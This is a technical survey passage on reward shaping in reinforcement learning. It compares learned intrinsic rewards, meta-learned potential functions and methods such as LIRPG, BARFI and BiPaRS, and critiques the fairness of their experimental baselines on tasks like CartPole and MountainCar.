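*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea behind PGRD from planners to policy-gradient agents. Its method, LIRPG, trains two networks at once. The policy network learns from the task reward plus λ times an intrinsic reward. The second network computes that intrinsic reward, a value between −1 and 1, from the current state and action, and learns from the task reward alone.

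Each iteration starts with an ordinary policy update, which moves the policy's weights from θ to

θ' = θ + α Σ ψ(sₜ, aₜ)(Gₜ + λIₜ),

where Gₜ is the task return from step t onwards, Iₜ is the discounted sum of intrinsic rewards from that step, and ψ is the direction that makes the action more likely. LIRPG then changes the reward's parameters η in the direction that would have made θ' better at the task. With J for the expected task return, the chain rule gives this direction as

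dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ')(dθ'/dη), where dθ'/dη = αλ Σ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) dIₜ/dη.

Estimating dJ/dθ' normally requires a new episode with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much its probability has changed, so learning the reward needs no extra experience.

In the one-step task from the discussion of policy gradients, a good action earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and the policy picks each half the time. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, adding 1 to the good action's intrinsic reward raises the policy's weight by an extra 0.05 when the agent takes that action, which increases the expected task return by about 0.0125. Adding 1 to the bad action's intrinsic reward lowers the expected return by about the same amount. The outer loop therefore raises the good action's intrinsic reward and lowers the bad action's.

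If the learned reward were a potential, this outer loop would have almost no signal for tuning it, because a potential doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. But potentials do affect actor-critic agents with an imperfect critic. Zheng and colleagues used actor-critic agents in all their experiments, so they could have tuned a potential in the same way, but they didn't test one.

The first test of LIRPG used A2C, an actor-critic method, on 15 Atari games, with 50 million steps and five runs per game. The learned reward improved the score in every game, and by more than 10% on a human-normalized scale in nine. However, the plotted scores use the best of 24 combinations of two settings for the learned reward in each game, while the agent without it kept its default settings. A stronger baseline added a small constant reward at each step, and the learned reward did not beat it in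 Asterix or Space Invaders.

The tests on five simulated robots were fairer, because LIRPG used the same settings for every robot. The learner, PPO, received its accumulated task reward only once every 20 steps. Over 1 million steps and ten runs, the learned reward significantly improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, Ant. The step count includes the experience used to learn the reward, since the policy and reward networks learned from the same episodes.

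Zheng and colleagues also trained the policy on the learned reward alone. This policy did about as well as one trained on both the learned and task rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A potential could not replace the task reward, since it makes sense only as an addition to one.

### Rewards with a memory

LIRPG's reward depends only on the current state and action. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses a reward that depends on the agent's lifetime so far. A lifetime is all the episodes in which one agent, starting with a random policy, trains on one task. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, computes the reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime, including the task rewards. The agent pursues only this intrinsic reward.

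The outer loop trains this network over many lifetimes to maximize the task reward of a whole lifetime. Differentiating through thousands of policy updates is infeasible, so the method differentiates through five at a time. A second recurrent network estimates the task reward over the rest of the lifetime.

In the first of four grid tasks, Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four rooms and must find an invisible goal, which stays in the same cell for all 200 episodes of a lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal and then to keep returning there. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

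In Random ABC, each episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. Each object's reward is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, from −1 to 1 for A, −0.5 to 0 for B, and 0 to 0.5 for C. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C in the first few episodes, and then return to whichever was better. This came close to a strategy Zheng and colleagues had designed by hand.

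Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open any of the three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best strategy. In a fourth task, A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward started to penalize the agent for its current choice. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster to the new values.

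### What a function of the state cannot express

A potential that depends only on the agent's position cannot express these strategies. Suppose an 11-cell corridor has a hidden goal at the left end in half of all lifetimes and at the right end in the other half. With γ = 0.9, a natural choice for Φ is the average of V* over the two cases. In the cell two steps from the left end, moving left earns −0.05 and moving right earns −0.09. An agent that found the goal on the right in its first episode still gets the larger penalty for moving right from that cell in its second. In a tabular agent this effect fades, as it does for any fixed potential, but a reward with memory can change which direction it favors as soon as the agent finds the goal.

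An unrestricted reward without memory has the same problem. In an ablation, Zheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the current step, and agents did worse in these tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from memory, which potentials can also have. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* both extend potentials so that they can depend on the agent's history as well as its current state.

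Random ABC shows a limit of the potential-based form, at least if Φ is zero at the end of every episode. On average, A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that maximizes the return of its first episode goes to C. Over 50 episodes, always choosing C earns 12.5 on average, while trying A, then C, and then always choosing the better one earns about 19. An unrestricted reward can make the first visit to A worthwhile by adding a bonus. A potential adds the same constant to the return of every episode from a given start, so it can affect the choice between A and C only through the agent's learning errors.

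Zheng and colleagues found a related effect in an ablation where the outer loop maximized the return of single episodes instead of whole lifetimes. The resulting rewards did worse in Random ABC, Key-Box and the task with swapping values. An exploratory episode can end in a loss, and an objective that covers only that episode gives no credit for what the agent learned from it.

### The price of the outer loop

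Finding these rewards took far more experience than any one agent needs to learn its task. Zheng and colleagues updated the reward 200,000 times, averaging each update over 64 parallel lifetimes with five policy updates apiece. Multiplying these numbers by the number of steps per policy update gives the rough totals below.

| Task | Longest possible lifetime, in steps | Outer-loop experience, in steps |
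|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 20,000 | 512 million |
| Random ABC | 500 | 256 million |
| Key-Box | 500,000 | 1,024 million |
| A and C swap values | 10,000 | 256 million |

For Random ABC, the outer loop used the equivalent of at least 512,000 complete lifetimes of experience. Even if the learned reward saved each later agent an entire lifetime of training, more than half a million agents would have to use it to offset that experience.

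A designer with that much experience could also train a policy directly. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with RL², a recurrent policy trained across lifetimes, which learned faster because it could already move around the grid. Agents trained on the learned reward had to learn what to do from scratch, but they eventually performed about as well.

The learned reward's advantage over RL² was that it transferred better. It still worked when left was swapped with right and up with down, when four diagonal moves were added, and when a Q-learner replaced the actor-critic agent. RL² did poorly with the swapped moves and could not be applied directly to the larger set of moves. The learned reward transferred because it mostly reflects where the agent goes, not which action takes it there. A potential over states has the same property.

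### Learning rewards without differentiating through the agent

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) avoids differentiating through the agent's updates. It treats the reward function as a second reinforcement-learning agent, whose action at each step is the reward it gives to the first. Both agents learn with PPO. The outer agent treats the inner agent's learning as part of an unpredictable environment. This makes the outer agent's training signal noisier, but the method works with any inner learner and needs less computation per update.

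They tested it on a simulated robot arm from the MetaWorld benchmark, with separate experiments for reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button. Each had 50 variations for training and 50 for testing, and the arm's observations didn't include the goal's position. An inner agent learned from only 4,000 steps (eight episodes) and updated its policy after every four episodes.

In all three experiments, agents succeeded more often with the learned reward than with either a sparse reward for success or MetaWorld's hand-designed shaped reward. With the sparse reward, they made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well on the test variations as on the training ones. Another experiment used ten kinds of training task, and success rates were considerably lower on five kinds that the outer loop had never used.

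The inner PPO settings were the same for all three rewards, but the comparison was otherwise uneven. Pappalardo and colleagues scored the outer agent with the shaped reward during meta-training, so the learned reward combined information from that reward with experience from earlier tasks. They ran five seeds for the ordinary rewards but only three for the learned one because meta-training required so much computation, with a single outer update using data from 30 inner agents. The result is strong evidence that agents can learn faster from a learned reward than from a hand-designed one when training is very short, but they did not compare the learned reward with a learned potential.

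### Learning a potential across tasks

In earlier work on learned potentials, *Multi-Task Evolutionary Shaping Without Pre-Specified Representations* (Snel and Whiteson, 2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to find shaping functions from earlier tasks that speed up learning on new ones. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Snel and Whiteson, 2011) compared several shaping functions and found that the most intuitive one is not always the best. The corridor with the hidden goal is one case where the intuitive choice of averaging V* over tasks misleads the agent.

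*Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2014) treats potentials as a way to store what stays the same across tasks. According to Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, this approach first learned each task's optimal values and then fitted one potential to all of them, using simple linear models. They object that values from conflicting tasks cancel out in the average, and that the method does not prepare the potential to adapt to a particular new task.

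Zou and colleagues had proposed a solution in their 2019 preprint, with V* as the target because it makes the expected reward of each step reveal whether the step was a mistake. Their network has two output heads. The value head gives one number V(s) per state, and the advantage head gives a number A(s, a) for each action. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, ·).

The last term ensures that V(s) always equals the highest Q-value in the state, so V is V* if the Q-values are correct. Without this term, the network could add 10 to V and subtract 10 from every A and leave Q unchanged, so Q would not determine V.

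The outer loop looks for starting weights from which the network can adapt quickly to any task in the family. In the 2021 version, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training tasks.
2. Collect experience in each task with the current network.
3. For each task, take one Q-learning step from the shared starting weights, which produces a separate adapted network.
4. Measure the Q-learning error of each adapted network, and change the shared starting weights to reduce the average error.

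Step 4 differentiates through step 3, as in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the general method Zou and colleagues build on. In the 2019 version, step 4 instead moved the shared network's Q-values towards those of the adapted networks.

Neither version measures how fast an agent learns with the resulting potential. The outer loop makes the value estimates accurate and relies on V* being a good potential, while Zheng and colleagues' outer loop improves the task return. An accurate V* is not always the potential that gives the fastest learning. Lowering V* slightly made tabular learning more efficient in Müller and Kudenko's grid, and a tuned potential beat V* for one planner in the Marble Maze. An outer loop that tuned potentials for learning speed might therefore do better.

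### Using the potential on a new task

Zou and colleagues use the value head in two ways. In the simpler one, they keep V fixed, discard the advantage head, and train a new agent from random weights on the new task, adding γV(s') − V(s) to its reward. This works with any learner and any action set because V depends only on the state.

The other use keeps the whole network and adapts it to the new task by alternating between two updates, one for each head. The first trains A on the shaped reward, with V as the potential. The second moves V(s) towards V(s) + max A(s, ·), so that V approaches the new task's V*. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also keeps improving its potential throughout training.

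Their proof for the first update shows that shaping plays a smaller part here than the description suggests. The error for the advantage head is

r + γV(s') − V(s) + γ max A(s', ·) − A(s, a),

which equals the error of an ordinary Q-learner whose Q-values are V + A. The potential adds nothing to this error that the network doesn't already contain. The difference from plain Q-learning with the same starting weights is that each update trains one head at a time.

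The first tests used CartPole, with pole lengths between 0.25 and 5 and a maximum reward of 200 per episode. Meta-training the potential took 500 outer-loop iterations with ten tasks each. On 40 new pole lengths, with five seeds, the median agent reached 200 after 4 updates with shaping and after 8 with plain MAML, which started from the same weights.

This twofold gain may come partly from how updates were counted. In the same preprint's maze experiments, one update with shaping consists of two gradient steps, one for each head. If Zou and colleagues counted the same way in CartPole, both methods needed eight gradient steps, although the shaped agent could still have needed less experience. Raising V without lowering A at the same time also changes V + A faster than ordinary Q-learning would, which may act partly like a higher learning rate.

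The tests with a fixed potential better isolate the effect of shaping because they compare identical new agents with and without it. In CartPole, DQN agents reached a return of 200 with the potential, but those without it had not by the end of the test. Zou and colleagues then changed the actions from a fixed push left or right to a force of any size, and trained agents with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The potential, learned only with the two fixed pushes, still sped up learning considerably. Without it, returns initially fell below 25.

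They also generated grid mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and a limit of 50 steps. One set had 800 empty ten-by-ten grids for meta-training, and the other had 4,000 eight-by-eight grids in which each cell contained an obstacle with probability 0.2. In both sets, agents on new maps learned faster and more steadily with the potential, whether it was fixed or adapted.

### The 2021 comparison

The 2021 paper used larger task families and more baselines. CoinRun is a video game with generated levels, which the agent sees as pixels.

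| Task family | Training tasks | Outer-loop iterations | New tasks for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 200 | 40 |
| Eight-by-eight mazes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| CoinRun | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

Zou and colleagues ran five seeds per method and gave all methods the same number of environment steps and updates during meta-training. In all three families, their potentials led to faster learning than those from a network trained on all tasks together but not trained to adapt. This was true even when that network used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

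In two control experiments in the mazes, agents with random noise or an untrained network in place of the learned potential still had a median return of zero at the end of the test. Every potential preserves the optimal policy, but a bad one can evidently keep a neural network from finding it for a long time.

On a new maze, the learned potential roughly matched the true values, but it fell too quickly with distance from the goal and sometimes differed between cells at equal distances. The faster drop may have helped, because if Φ falls by 10% per step instead of the correct 1% at γ = 0.99, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.1 × Φ(s) instead of zero. The unequal values are a more serious problem, because the true values of neighboring cells differ by only about 0.01.

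The learned potential also beat two hand-designed ones, based on Manhattan and straight-line distance to the goal, both of which beat no shaping. Neither distance accounts for obstacles, while the learned potential takes the whole map as input. Since all three are potentials, these results don't measure how much learning speed is lost by restricting rewards to the potential-based form.

### Potentials against unrestricted rewards

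Zou and colleagues also report in their abstract that the potentials outperform learned intrinsic rewards. They tested two such methods. For the first, they used a version of Zheng and colleagues' 2020 method and trained new agents with its learned reward. The second, NoRML by Yang and colleagues, learns an advantage function, which rates each action directly, instead of a reward. Pappalardo and colleagues tested learned rewards and learned advantages separately and found advantages slightly better in some tasks, so the NoRML result is only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

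Both methods needed several times more training than the potentials to reach comparable performance, so Zou and colleagues put the methods' curves in an appendix instead of the main plots. They add that these methods "do catch up" after much longer training with more data and updates. The result therefore concerns how quickly each method learns from limited experience, and doesn't show that the best potential is better than the best unrestricted reward.

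Even that advantage may have come from the learner rather than the form of the reward. The potential-based method used DQN agents, which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Both rival methods used policy-gradient agents, which need fresh experience after each change of policy. Zou and colleagues also tested the original policy-gradient version of MAML, which has no learned reward, and it performed too badly to appear within the range of their plots. That version used the ordinary task reward, so a change in the form of the reward can't explain its poor performance.

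They could have avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reward to the same DQN agent. Zheng and colleagues had already shown that a reward learned with actor-critic agents can also train a Q-learner.

Equal budgets were fair in one sense, since a designer with little data needs a method that works with little data. But Zheng and colleagues used 200,000 outer updates in grids of similar size. If the equal budget in the mazes meant 1,000 outer updates for every method, the unrestricted reward got 1/200 as many as in its original experiments. Zou and colleagues also set up the rival methods themselves and required every method to use the same data-collection settings, including the number of steps per update. Policy-gradient methods typically need larger batches, so these settings probably suited the potentials better.

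The choice of tasks also favored potentials. In the mazes, the agent's input includes the goal and all obstacles, so it has no hidden facts to discover over several episodes, and V* is a fixed function of what the agent sees. CartPole hides the length of the pole, but an upright pole is a good state at any length. But in Empty Rooms and Random ABC, the best behavior depends on what happened in earlier episodes, and Zheng and colleagues' reward has its main advantage on such tasks. A potential without memory would probably have done worse on them, but an unrestricted reward without memory also did worse.

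The learning curves for new tasks leave out the meta-training that both methods require. This omission matters a great deal in the mazes, where Zou and colleagues concede that tabular agents would learn very fast, though each would have to start again on every new map. A designer with a single small maze would therefore do better without meta-training. For a large family of related tasks, the 2021 results favor learning a potential when experience is limited. How much learning speed is lost by requiring the potential-based form will remain unknown until someone tunes both forms for the same learner, with the same memory and outer-loop objective.

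## CartPole and MountainCar: a reported failure of potential-based shaping

Zou and colleagues found that potentials beat learned intrinsic rewards. Gupta and colleagues reported a far larger gap in the opposite direction. In the same paper, they proved that a potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. In CartPole, with at most 500 steps per episode, agents with their learned reward scored 487. Agents given the same information in what Gupta and colleagues called potential-based form scored 9, so the pole fell almost at once.

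### How BARFI learns a reward

Their method, BARFI, starts from a hint that a designer has written as a reward. The outer loop learns how to blend this hint with the task reward:

learned reward = w₁(s) + w₂(s) × task reward + w₃(s) × hint,

where all three weights can differ from state to state. If the hint misleads the agent in some state, the outer loop can set w₃ to zero there or make it negative. In a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal, Gupta and colleagues added a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the center. Agents that simply received both rewards learned to circle around the center, while BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus there. A potential of 50 in the center would also have removed the incentive to circle, because the agent would lose 50 on leaving.

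To improve the weights, the outer loop must know how they affect the policy that the inner loop ends up with. LIRPG, the method of Zheng and colleagues, differentiates through a single policy update. BARFI instead uses the fact that the average update is zero once learning has settled. Let Δ(θ, η) be that update, with θ for the policy's weights and η for the reward's parameters. If η changes a little, θ must change so that Δ stays at zero, which gives

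dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂η).

For example, if Δ = 2η − 4θ, learning settles at θ = η/2, and the formula gives the correct derivative, −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = 0.5. The outer loop doesn't need to retrace the updates that produced the policy, which saves memory. With many weights, ∂Δ/∂θ is a matrix too large to invert, so BARFI approximates its inverse with the first few terms of a series. The inner loop also starts from the previous policy each time and stops after 15 updates, whether or not learning has settled.

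Many blends lead to the same final policy, including the one that ignores the hint. To favor blends that speed up learning, the outer loop also adjusts the inner agent's discount factor, which starts at 0.99, and its objective penalizes high values. An agent with a low discount factor can do well at the task only if the learned reward shows soon after each action whether that action was good.

### The hints and the scores

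For CartPole, Gupta and colleagues tuned a simple controller by hand until it could balance the pole. The good hint gave the agent a reward of 5 for choosing the same action as the controller and −1 for choosing the other. The bad hint reversed the signs.

In this version of MountainCar, the only task reward was 1 for reaching the top of the hill. One hint gave the agent 1 for pushing in the direction the car was already moving, which builds momentum. The other hint was the car's speed, which is only partly helpful because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction.

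| Reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, momentum hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Task reward plus hint | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Task reward plus "potential" | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the hint was good, simply adding it worked at least as well as BARFI. The outer loop was useful when the hint was bad or only partly helpful, which is also when designers want the potential-based guarantee.

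The CartPole scores in the last row are suspicious. Potential-based shaping should protect an agent from a bad hint, but it shouldn't make the agent score almost perfectly with the bad hint and very poorly with the good one.

### Why the good hint failed

The CartPole hints depend on the action, and so does the momentum hint. Gupta and colleagues wrote that there was "no prescribed way" to turn such hints into potentials, and used

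F = γ hint(s', a') − hint(s, a).

This is the formula Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003, without the correction to the agent's choice of action that makes it safe. The bonuses with the good CartPole hint and γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| This action | Next action | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the controller | Matches | −0.05 |
| Matches the controller | Differs | −5.99 |
| Differs from the controller | Matches | 5.95 |
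| Differs from the controller | Differs | 0.01 |

An agent that always follows the controller therefore receives a small penalty on every step, and one that never follows it receives a small bonus. Gupta and colleagues themselves explain that when γ is below 1, a steady positive hint turns into a negative reward, which may deter the agent from good actions. They also say that the dependence on actions compromises the guarantee.

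Each penalty is only 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, but over a long episode the discounted penalties credited to each action add up to about −5. In general, the bonuses telescope to −hint(s, a) if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. So the formula lowers the return credited to a matching action by 5 and raises the return credited to a differing action by 1.

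That gives the wrong action an advantage of 6. A single wrong push usually loses the agent much less reward than that, because it can still recover on the next step. But the wrong action has the same advantage on that step too, so the agent learns to push the wrong way every time, and the pole falls after about nine steps.

With the bad hint, all the signs are reversed, and the formula favors the controller's action by 6. In effect, each action gets the opposite of its hint. This is why the good hint in this form did as badly as simply adding the bad hint, while the bad hint in this form did as well as simply adding the good one. The momentum hint failed in MountainCar for the same reason, because the formula lowered the return for every push that built up momentum.

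### The same kind of advice in a valid form

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues had already published a correction for policy gradients in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019). They derived the leftover term −Φ(s, a), pointed out that it biases the update, and proposed adding Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent updates its policy. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes a way to use such potentials with policy gradients.

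In REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that uses complete returns, adding the term back cancels the shaping, so the agent learns exactly as it would without advice. In an actor-critic agent, the critic still learns from the shaped rewards, so the advice can affect the policy until the critic's estimates converge.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a "look-back" form, which uses the previous action instead of the next one:

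F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ.

The bonuses from the current step onwards now leave a term that depends only on the previous state and action. The current action can't change that term, so the update needs no correction.

They tried both forms in a version of MountainCar where the agent chooses how hard to push. The agent receives a reward of 100 at the top and loses reward for the energy it uses. Many agents therefore learn to stay still at the bottom. The potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of motion and 0 otherwise, which is nearly the same hint that scored 0.00 for Gupta and colleagues. The table gives the share of ten runs in which an actor-critic agent learned to reach the top.

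| Potential | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Position of the car | 20% |
| Momentum hint, next action, with correction | 40% |
| Momentum hint, look-back form | 100% |

The difference between 10% and 40% could easily be chance with so few runs, but the result for the look-back form is clear. Xiao and colleagues also found faster learning in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent has to jump over a puddle. Agents with look-back advice learned to reach the goal after about 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. Agents given a potential based on the state alone learned only slightly faster than those without advice.

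These results show that the momentum hint can work very well in potential-based form. The learner and the task rewards differed from those in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, so the results don't show how well a valid potential would have scored there.

### The speed hint was a fairer test

According to the appendix of the BARFI paper, the speed hint is the absolute value of the car's velocity, which depends only on the state. The ordinary formula γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is therefore valid, apart from a small error if the potential was not zero at the top of the hill. Only this one of the four tests compares the learned reward with a real potential, and the potential still scored 0.00.

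We should expect this for a REINFORCE agent. The task reward is zero until the car first reaches the top, which rarely happens by chance, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from, whatever potential is used. An unrestricted reward for speed gives it something to learn from immediately.

Gupta and colleagues also ran the potential with an actor-critic agent, which can learn from potentials while its critic is inaccurate. But the speed in MountainCar never exceeds 0.07, so the agent gains at most 0.07 in total as it accelerates from rest to full speed. Simply adding the speed to the reward gave the agent up to 0.07 on every step, a much stronger signal. However, an agent that swings back and forth forever at an average speed of 0.02 then collects a discounted total of 2, twice the reward for reaching the top, which may be why simple addition reached only 0.63.

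Speed works as a potential with a different learner. It let Müller and Kudenko's DQN agents solve MountainCar reliably, which they did not do without shaping. After scaling and the exponential transformation, this potential varied by 31 instead of 0.07. Their task also penalized each step instead of giving a single reward at the top, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the learner and how much from the scale.

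Other potentials have done worse in MountainCar. In *BAMDP Shaping*, a potential based on the car's displacement didn't help PPO agents, and in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the potential based on position barely helped. The car has to drive away from the goal to gather momentum, and both potentials penalize it for this. These failures are evidence against using position as a potential, but they aren't evidence against the potential-based form itself.

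### BiPaRS: learned weights and another doubtful baseline

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier proposed BiPaRS, which learns only the weights on the shaping reward and leaves the task reward unchanged. The paper tests three ways of estimating how the weights affect the policy. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, the second differentiates through the latest policy update, and the third also tracks the effects of earlier updates.

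In this version of CartPole, the only task reward is a penalty of 1 if the pole falls. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and each method used PPO in 20 runs of 1.2 million steps. A good hint gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. When the agent could only choose between left and right, PPO alone reached about 170 steps. Every method that used the hint came close to 200, including adding it directly to the reward and a method that was meant to be potential-based.

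With a harmful hint, which penalized the agent for reducing the lean, simple addition and the supposedly potential-based method both did badly throughout training. Two versions of BiPaRS learned negative weights and reached about 180 steps when the agent could also choose how hard to push. When Hu and colleagues trained new agents with the weights learned from the harmful hint, they learned faster than in the first test and ended up with better policies than PPO without a hint.

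A single weight for the whole task led to faster learning than BiPaRS's more detailed weights, with both the good hint and the harmful one. BiPaRS did better only when the hint was helpful for a pole leaning to one side and harmful for a pole leaning to the other.

Hu and colleagues also tested five simulated robots, with a hint that discouraged strong movements and so conflicted with the task. On Hopper, two versions of BiPaRS did far better than all the other methods. Both first reduced the force of the robot's movements, in line with the hint, and later increased it again.

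The only potential-based method in these comparisons was dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed in 2015. DPBA learns a potential over states and actions from the hint, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out its update rule. The rule moves Φ(s, a) towards −hint + γΦ(s', a'). Once Φ has settled, rearranging gives

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = hint

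on average. The agent then receives the hint itself, as it would under simple addition, which explains why the two methods succeeded and failed together. Bahrpeyma cites work from 2020 and 2022 that showed, both by proof and by experiment, that DPBA can change the optimal policy. The poor results with the harmful hint therefore don't count against valid potentials, and neither does the gap on Hopper.

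### How much of the gap comes from the potential-based form

The formula reversed the hint in CartPole, so the 478-point gap there is not evidence about valid potentials. The same is true of the 0.99 gap with the momentum hint and the potential's apparent win with the bad hint. Only the 0.90 gap with the speed hint can still count as evidence.

With REINFORCE, that gap may well be a real loss from the restriction. Designers who have to use REINFORCE with such a sparse reward give up nearly all the benefit that shaping could offer, though those who can switch to a learner such as DQN or an actor-critic agent may lose much less.

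Even the gap of 0.90 doesn't measure the loss precisely. Gupta and colleagues don't give a score for the task reward alone in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the potential slowed learning or had no effect. BARFI also tuned the weight of the hint in every state, while the potential used the hint at its original scale. BARFI's inner agent learned repeatedly from stored episodes, and the settings listed for the other agents don't include a store of episodes. Finally, the scores measure how well the agents performed, not how many steps they needed to learn, so they can't be converted into a loss of learning speed.

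## Rewards that keep the optimal policy without being potentials

Unrestricted methods such as BARFI give up both the potential-based form and the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. A designer who knows enough about the task can write a reward that keeps this guarantee without being potential-based. Comparing such rewards with potential-based ones separates the learning speed lost to the form from the speed lost to keeping the optimal policy unchanged.

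### When potentials are the only safe choice

Ng and colleagues proved that only potentials are certain to keep the optimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". (They also allow multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant.) The theorem therefore applies to a designer who must choose the bonus without knowing where actions lead or what the task rewards. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take it to mean that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, which is a stronger claim. Broader classes of rewards also keep the optimal policy, including corrections for exploration bonuses that depend on the agent's actions.

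In the chain of A, B and the goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, suppose the designer adds only a penalty of 1 for stepping from B back to A. This penalty keeps the optimal policy, because the best route never steps back, but it is not potential-based. If the potential is zero at the goal, Φ(B) must be zero because the step from B to the goal has no bonus. Φ(A) must then also be zero, because the step from A to B has no bonus. With both potentials at zero, a potential-based reward would give no penalty for stepping back.

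Now suppose A has a second exit worth 2. From B, going back to A is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the goal is worth 1. The penalty lowers 1.8 to 0.8, so the agent wrongly heads for the goal. A potential would leave the original difference of 0.8 between the two moves unchanged. The designer can safely use the penalty only if they know that A has no such exit.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the 1999 result by characterizing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The paper studies rewards inferred from data such as demonstrations. Many rewards fit the same data equally well, and the differences between them may not matter.

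For a finite task, the Bellman equation shows what these rewards look like. Give each state any number U(s), with zero at the end of an episode. Set the expected reward of every optimal action to

U(s) − γE[U(s')],

and that of every other action to anything lower. U is then the optimal value in the new task, and the optimal actions are the same as before. Every reward that preserves the set of optimal policies has this structure.

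A potential changes only U, which becomes V* − Φ. Without this restriction, the designer can also choose how heavily to penalize each wrong action and how much the reward varies with luck. In the five-by-five grid, 56 of the 96 moves are wrong, so the designer can choose 56 penalties in addition to the 24 values of the potential, or 80 numbers in total. But they must first know which 56 moves are wrong.

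### Wider action gaps

The action gap in a state is the difference in optimal value between the best and second-best actions. A potential subtracts Φ(s) from both values, so it never changes the gap. In state B of the original chain, the gap is 0.19 with any potential, while the penalty for stepping back widens it to 1.19.

A wide gap makes a learner more tolerant of errors. A greedy agent whose estimates may each be wrong by up to 0.1 is certain to choose correctly only where the gap exceeds 0.2. This could matter a great deal for neural networks, whose estimates are rarely exact.

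Some tabular learners gain no speed from a reward that isn't potential-based. In a deterministic grid with a value table that starts at zero, a greedy agent makes the same choices whether it gets V* as the potential or a reward of 0 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. This is because both rewards push only the values of wrong moves it has tried below zero. In the 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95, the second reward widens the smallest gap in value between correct and wrong moves from about 0.0045 to 1, but the agent still needs the same number of steps.

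### Designing rewards for a known policy

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for rewards that teach a chosen target policy as quickly as possible. They counted the time steps at which the learner's preferred action matched the target policy, because returns under different rewards aren't comparable.

They first drew about 10 million random rewards for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell, giving every state a number between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 of these rewards made the target policy optimal. They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the 5,000, and its speed varied considerably even though all of them led to the same policy.

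Rewards with a low "subjective discount" reliably led to fast learning. The subjective discount is the smallest discount factor γ̃ such that the target policy is optimal at γ̃ and at every discount factor between γ̃ and the task's own. When it is low, an agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. The agent still learns with the task's discount factor, so the subjective discount is only a property of the reward.

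The design method uses a linear program to choose rewards between −1 and 1 that maximize δ, the minimum margin by which the target action beats every other action in every state. The margin must hold both at γ and at a chosen lower discount factor, called the subjective discount. Learning was best with an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest one.

In the textbook grid, the original reward was −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. The program's values were −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1, respectively. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the correct action 88% of the time with the new reward and 84% with the original.

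Part of this change is a potential. At γ = 0.95, the new reward equals the old one with the step penalty cut from 0.04 to about 0.016, plus a constant potential of 0.24, all multiplied by 0.81. The constant potential has the same effect as raising every starting value, which may explain some of the small gain.

### One reward at three scales

Sowerby and colleagues also compared three simple rewards in a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right end. The discount factor was 0.95.

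| Reward | At the goal | In other states | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | Undefined |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

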